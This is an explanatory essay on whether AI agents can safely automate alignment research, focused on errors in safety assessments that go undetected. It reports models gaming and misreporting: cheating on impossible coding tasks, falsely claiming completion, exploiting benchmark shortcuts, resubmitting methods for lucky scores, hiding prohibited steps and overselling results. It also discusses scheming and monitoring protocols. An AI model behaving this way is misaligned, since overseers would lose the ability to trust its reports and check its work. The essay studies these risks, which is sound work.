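The argument concerns a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps align the next. People first confirm that today's agents are trustworthy. Those agents then do much of the research needed to align a slightly stronger model, which does the same for its successor. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

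Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that this plan could fail because assessments look sound but are wrong. They set aside two other ways it could fail. An agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

The starting premise is that people can judge the safety of a powerful model only indirectly, because the direct test would be to put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. They then have to decide how much these reveal about the model's behaviour after release.

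The next premise is that people are bad at such decisions. It builds on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made in 2024. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus, which almost anyone can do. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

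Bowkis and colleagues consider three parts of alignment research the hardest to check: deciding what indirect measures show, combining related pieces of evidence, and steering a research programme. Steering includes dividing resources among projects and noticing when the whole programme is too narrow. As an example of experts sharing a mistake, they cite the nineteenth-century physicists who believed, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible "aether".

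If people misjudge these tasks, agents trained on human approval will learn the same misjudgements. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the agents' errors to be harder to find than those in human research, for several reasons. Training on approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model tend to share faults, so one copy is a poor check on another. Reviewers may have to hurry through a large volume of work, and some future arguments may be too difficult for any human reader.

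This comparison with human research is the least tested part of the argument. Current models present failures as successes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these cases, and neither figure has a human baseline. A direct test would give agents and people the same alignment problem and count the errors reviewers missed.

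The last premise is that alignment lacks a safe way to correct errors. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, though more reliably in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistake may be the release of a dangerous model.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, contrasts this with capabilities research. A company could train an AI system to make money on a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole business. Each step would measure success more directly and risk more money, but the company could survive several failures. Nobody could release a misaligned superintelligence and fix it after it caused a catastrophe. Griffin thinks much depends on how well lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones. If each model differs only slightly from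 the last, people may find their mistakes while the consequences are still small.

### When several studies rest on one assumption

Combining evidence can go wrong even when every study is competent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and that each has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five are wrong is

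0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that all five rest on one assumption, which fails with probability 0.1 and makes every study wrong when it does. Then all five are wrong at least 10% of the time, more than 300 times as often.

Each study can still have the same 0.2 probability of being wrong, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would see no difference. More studies of the same kind wouldn't help. With ten studies, the chance that all are wrong falls to about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but stays at 10% if they share the assumption. Testing the assumption would help far more. If an extra experiment cut its chance of failing to 2%, the chance that all the studies are wrong would also fall to about 2%.

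In the tomato project, five studies might all use photographs taken in bright sunlight, and so all find that the program works on new farms. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how language models behave. A careful reader could spot that assumption, but similarities that arise because the same model wrote the studies, or because their reviewers have the same biases, are harder to see.

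The connections can also change suddenly. Several studies might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If a new model learns to do so, they all fail at once, even though it was reasonable to count them separately before.

A laboratory could rely on a few key studies instead, but someone would have to choose them, and if an agent did, people would have to trust its judgement about which matter. Another option, proposed by some engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), is to draw a network of probabilities that records which pieces of evidence depend on one another. This makes the arithmetic correct, but only for the dependencies somebody has thought of.

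### Empirical and conceptual research

Some alignment research is harder to check than the rest. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they mainly check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what explains its result, but they can test their answers with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, people have to think and argue without those tests. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

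Much alignment research is empirical, like normal science. For example, researchers have found that training a language model on insecure code can make it notably misaligned, and others can repeat that experiment and test rival explanations. But an argument that an untested plan would keep a superintelligent system under control is conceptual. Part of any safety assessment is also conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

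How hard an idea is to come up with does not determine how hard it is to check. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. An agent's most original idea may therefore be easy to check, while its routine judgement that a test covers enough situations may be nearly impossible to verify.

Leike's distinction applies to individual tasks, and a fuzzy task can occur inside empirical research, where a later experiment may correct the result. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group contains many different kinds. Some tasks are hard to verify only because checking them is expensive, and one reader of that post expects AI to take these over much sooner than the rest. Training a full-sized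 model to see whether a safety method works may cost a great deal, but nobody has to judge the method by reading about it.

### From choosing the problem to writing the report

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method stops a model from lying. Each contribution to the project could fail in a different way:

| Contribution | A possible failure | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
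| Choosing the problem | The team studies lies to customers, but the serious danger is lies to the model's own developers | Outsiders who worry about different dangers |
| Designing the measure | The model scores well because it recognises the test | Someone who tries a disguised test or examines the model's internal workings |
| Having the idea | The training method does not reduce lying | The team, when it runs a good test |
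| Implementing it | A bug drops half of the training examples | Anyone who reads the code or reruns it |
| Interpreting the results | The team tests short conversations and concludes that the model is honest in long ones | An expert who suspects a difference and tests for it |
| Combining the results | The team counts five studies with a shared weakness as independent | Someone who knows all five studies well |
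| Writing up | The report leaves out the runs that failed | Anyone who compares it with the logs |

The choice of which problem to work on is hard to check because a neglected danger leaves no faulty document for a reviewer to find. Even a later incident might not show that another programme would have done better, because nobody ran the other programme. Before handing this choice to agents, a laboratory would need evidence that problems agents picked in the past turned out to matter. Collecting that evidence could take years, so it may be sensible for people to keep the choice for now. Leike (2026) estimates in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time researchers spend on alignment. They would take up more if agents produced a hundred times as many results to respond to.

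**Designing the measure.** The April AAR study shows how easily a carefully designed measure can fail. Wen and colleagues had put substantial effort into making their tests hard to cheat, but agents still found shortcuts, none of which the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics test, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. On the coding test, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Agents also uncovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Some shortcuts worked on test data that differed from the training data, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed them.

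People caught these tricks because they knew what the score was meant to represent. If an agent designs the measure, any flaw in it affects all the research that uses it. Before letting agents design measures, a laboratory would need a way to test them. One approach is to train models with hidden objectives and see whether a proposed measure detects those objectives. Carlsmith cites an experiment that tested several model-auditing methods this way.

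Ideas are among the easiest contributions to check when there is a sound measure of results, because a method that doesn't work gets a low score whoever thought of it. Delegating idea generation to an AI agent requires tests that the agent cannot see or influence, followed by trials on new data and larger models. Conceptual research has no such tests, so an idea there is as hard to check as the argument for it.

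Another person or agent can check an implementation by rerunning the code and comparing it with the plan. In the August AAR study, Chen and colleagues had one monitoring model approve each program before it ran, and another reject any program that differed materially from its written description. The remaining risk comes from small judgements within a well-defined task. For example, an agent writing a program to provoke lies must decide which situations to create and which answers count as lies. Most of these choices will not matter much, but people cannot examine all of them, so the laboratory needs a way to find the few that matter.

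AI help with this checking has had mixed results. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers trained a model to point out bugs that people had planted in code. The model became much better at finding them. But when people used its criticisms to decide whether a program was correct, the gain in their accuracy could have been due to chance. Criticisms from newer models may well be more useful.

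To judge an interpretation of results, a reader has to know which other explanations are plausible. People often rely partly on what they know about the author. Carlsmith compares this with a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi because the suspect could hardly have invented it. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same details would be much weaker evidence.

To hand over interpretation, people would therefore need evidence about the agent as well as its conclusions. They could give it completed projects that postdate its training data and compare its conclusions with what researchers later established. They could also test whether good judgement on easy questions carries over to harder ones that experts can still mark, then extrapolate to questions that nobody can mark. Bowkis and colleagues point out a weakness in such extrapolation. A model trained to predict the results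 of existing honesty tests may learn a lot about the tests but little about honesty if the tests don't measure it.

Combining results is difficult even for people with few pieces of evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. An outside reviewer could see that weakness, but a similar one would be much harder to see in an assessment that an agent had assembled from hundreds of studies.

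Before handing this work to agents, a laboratory could test whether they accurately forecast groups of related events, where treating the events as independent gives the wrong answer. In debate, a proposed method of supervision, two models argue opposite sides and a person settles the dispute by judging one decisive step. Debate would not be enough in its present form. In the example of the five studies, there may be no faulty step to find, because each study is sound within its stated uncertainty and the mistake lies in combining them.

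Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The condensed set would count as good if another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of all the original work. People could then read the whole set and would have fewer connections to track.

Misleading write-ups, like those in InnovationEval, are easy to expose if the logs are complete and somebody reads them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) finds that models oversell their work and play down problems mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Readers also depend most on the report for these tasks. Chen and colleagues gave agents less opportunity to do this by not letting them change a method's description after seeing its score.

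Agents may also need training in writing for the people who have to check their work. In the 2024 talk, Leike described training a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became more accurate as this training went on, but less accurate when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. The clearer model also solved fewer problems than it could have, so a laboratory might have to give up some performance to get reports it can check.

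### Can agreed benchmarks avoid the problem?

Chen and colleagues reply directly to the undetected-errors argument. They consider their kind of research comparatively safe to automate because they judge methods by benchmarks chosen in advance, so nobody has to be persuaded by an agent's reasoning. Their monitors did catch agents breaking rules that people could write down, by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, imitating a benchmark in the training data, and hiding prohibited steps.

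The reply works only where a good benchmark exists, and researchers disagree about how often one does. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. Leike lists it among the areas where researchers have made progress measurable, using PGR, the score from the April study. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which researchers have for small experiments but would not have for a model that knows things nobody else does. A good score on the small problem is evidence about the large one, but judging how strong that evidence is remains a fuzzy task.

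Benchmarks can also make agents look more capable than they are. *benchmarking real work* notes that strategy documents and exploratory research are hard to grade against a fixed list of criteria, so tests tend to leave out the least clearly defined work. A laboratory that used benchmark scores to decide what to delegate to agents might hand over tasks that only resemble the ones tested.

Somebody still has to design the evaluations, which Wen and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck. They argue that automating well-specified problems would give researchers more time for vaguer ones, which need human judgement more. This is compatible with the undetected-errors argument as long as people spend the time they save on designing evaluations. The danger comes later, if people cannot keep up and agents begin to choose the measures as well.

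These experiments have not yet produced ideas that people cannot understand. Wen and colleagues call the method that discards half of the training examples "alien", but they could understand and test it. A strange idea is not a problem if it makes a prediction that people can check. Wen and colleagues do expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward them only for results, and they suggest also training agents to be understandable.

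Leike suggests another way to compensate for weak judgement, which is to have models try many things, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication would remove lucky results and some bugs, but not a flaw in the measure, because every repetition would share it. Leike also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its scalable oversight research that year focused on them.

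Carlsmith is more hopeful that agents can help people supervise this kind of work, because methods of supervision can be tested by experiment. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people find them. They could also ask physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent string theory results with the help of a model that wasn't trained on those results. Agents that are good at empirical research could run many such experiments. The experiments are harder to design for philosophy and forecasting, the fields most like a safety assessment, because the right answer is often unknown or depends on future events.
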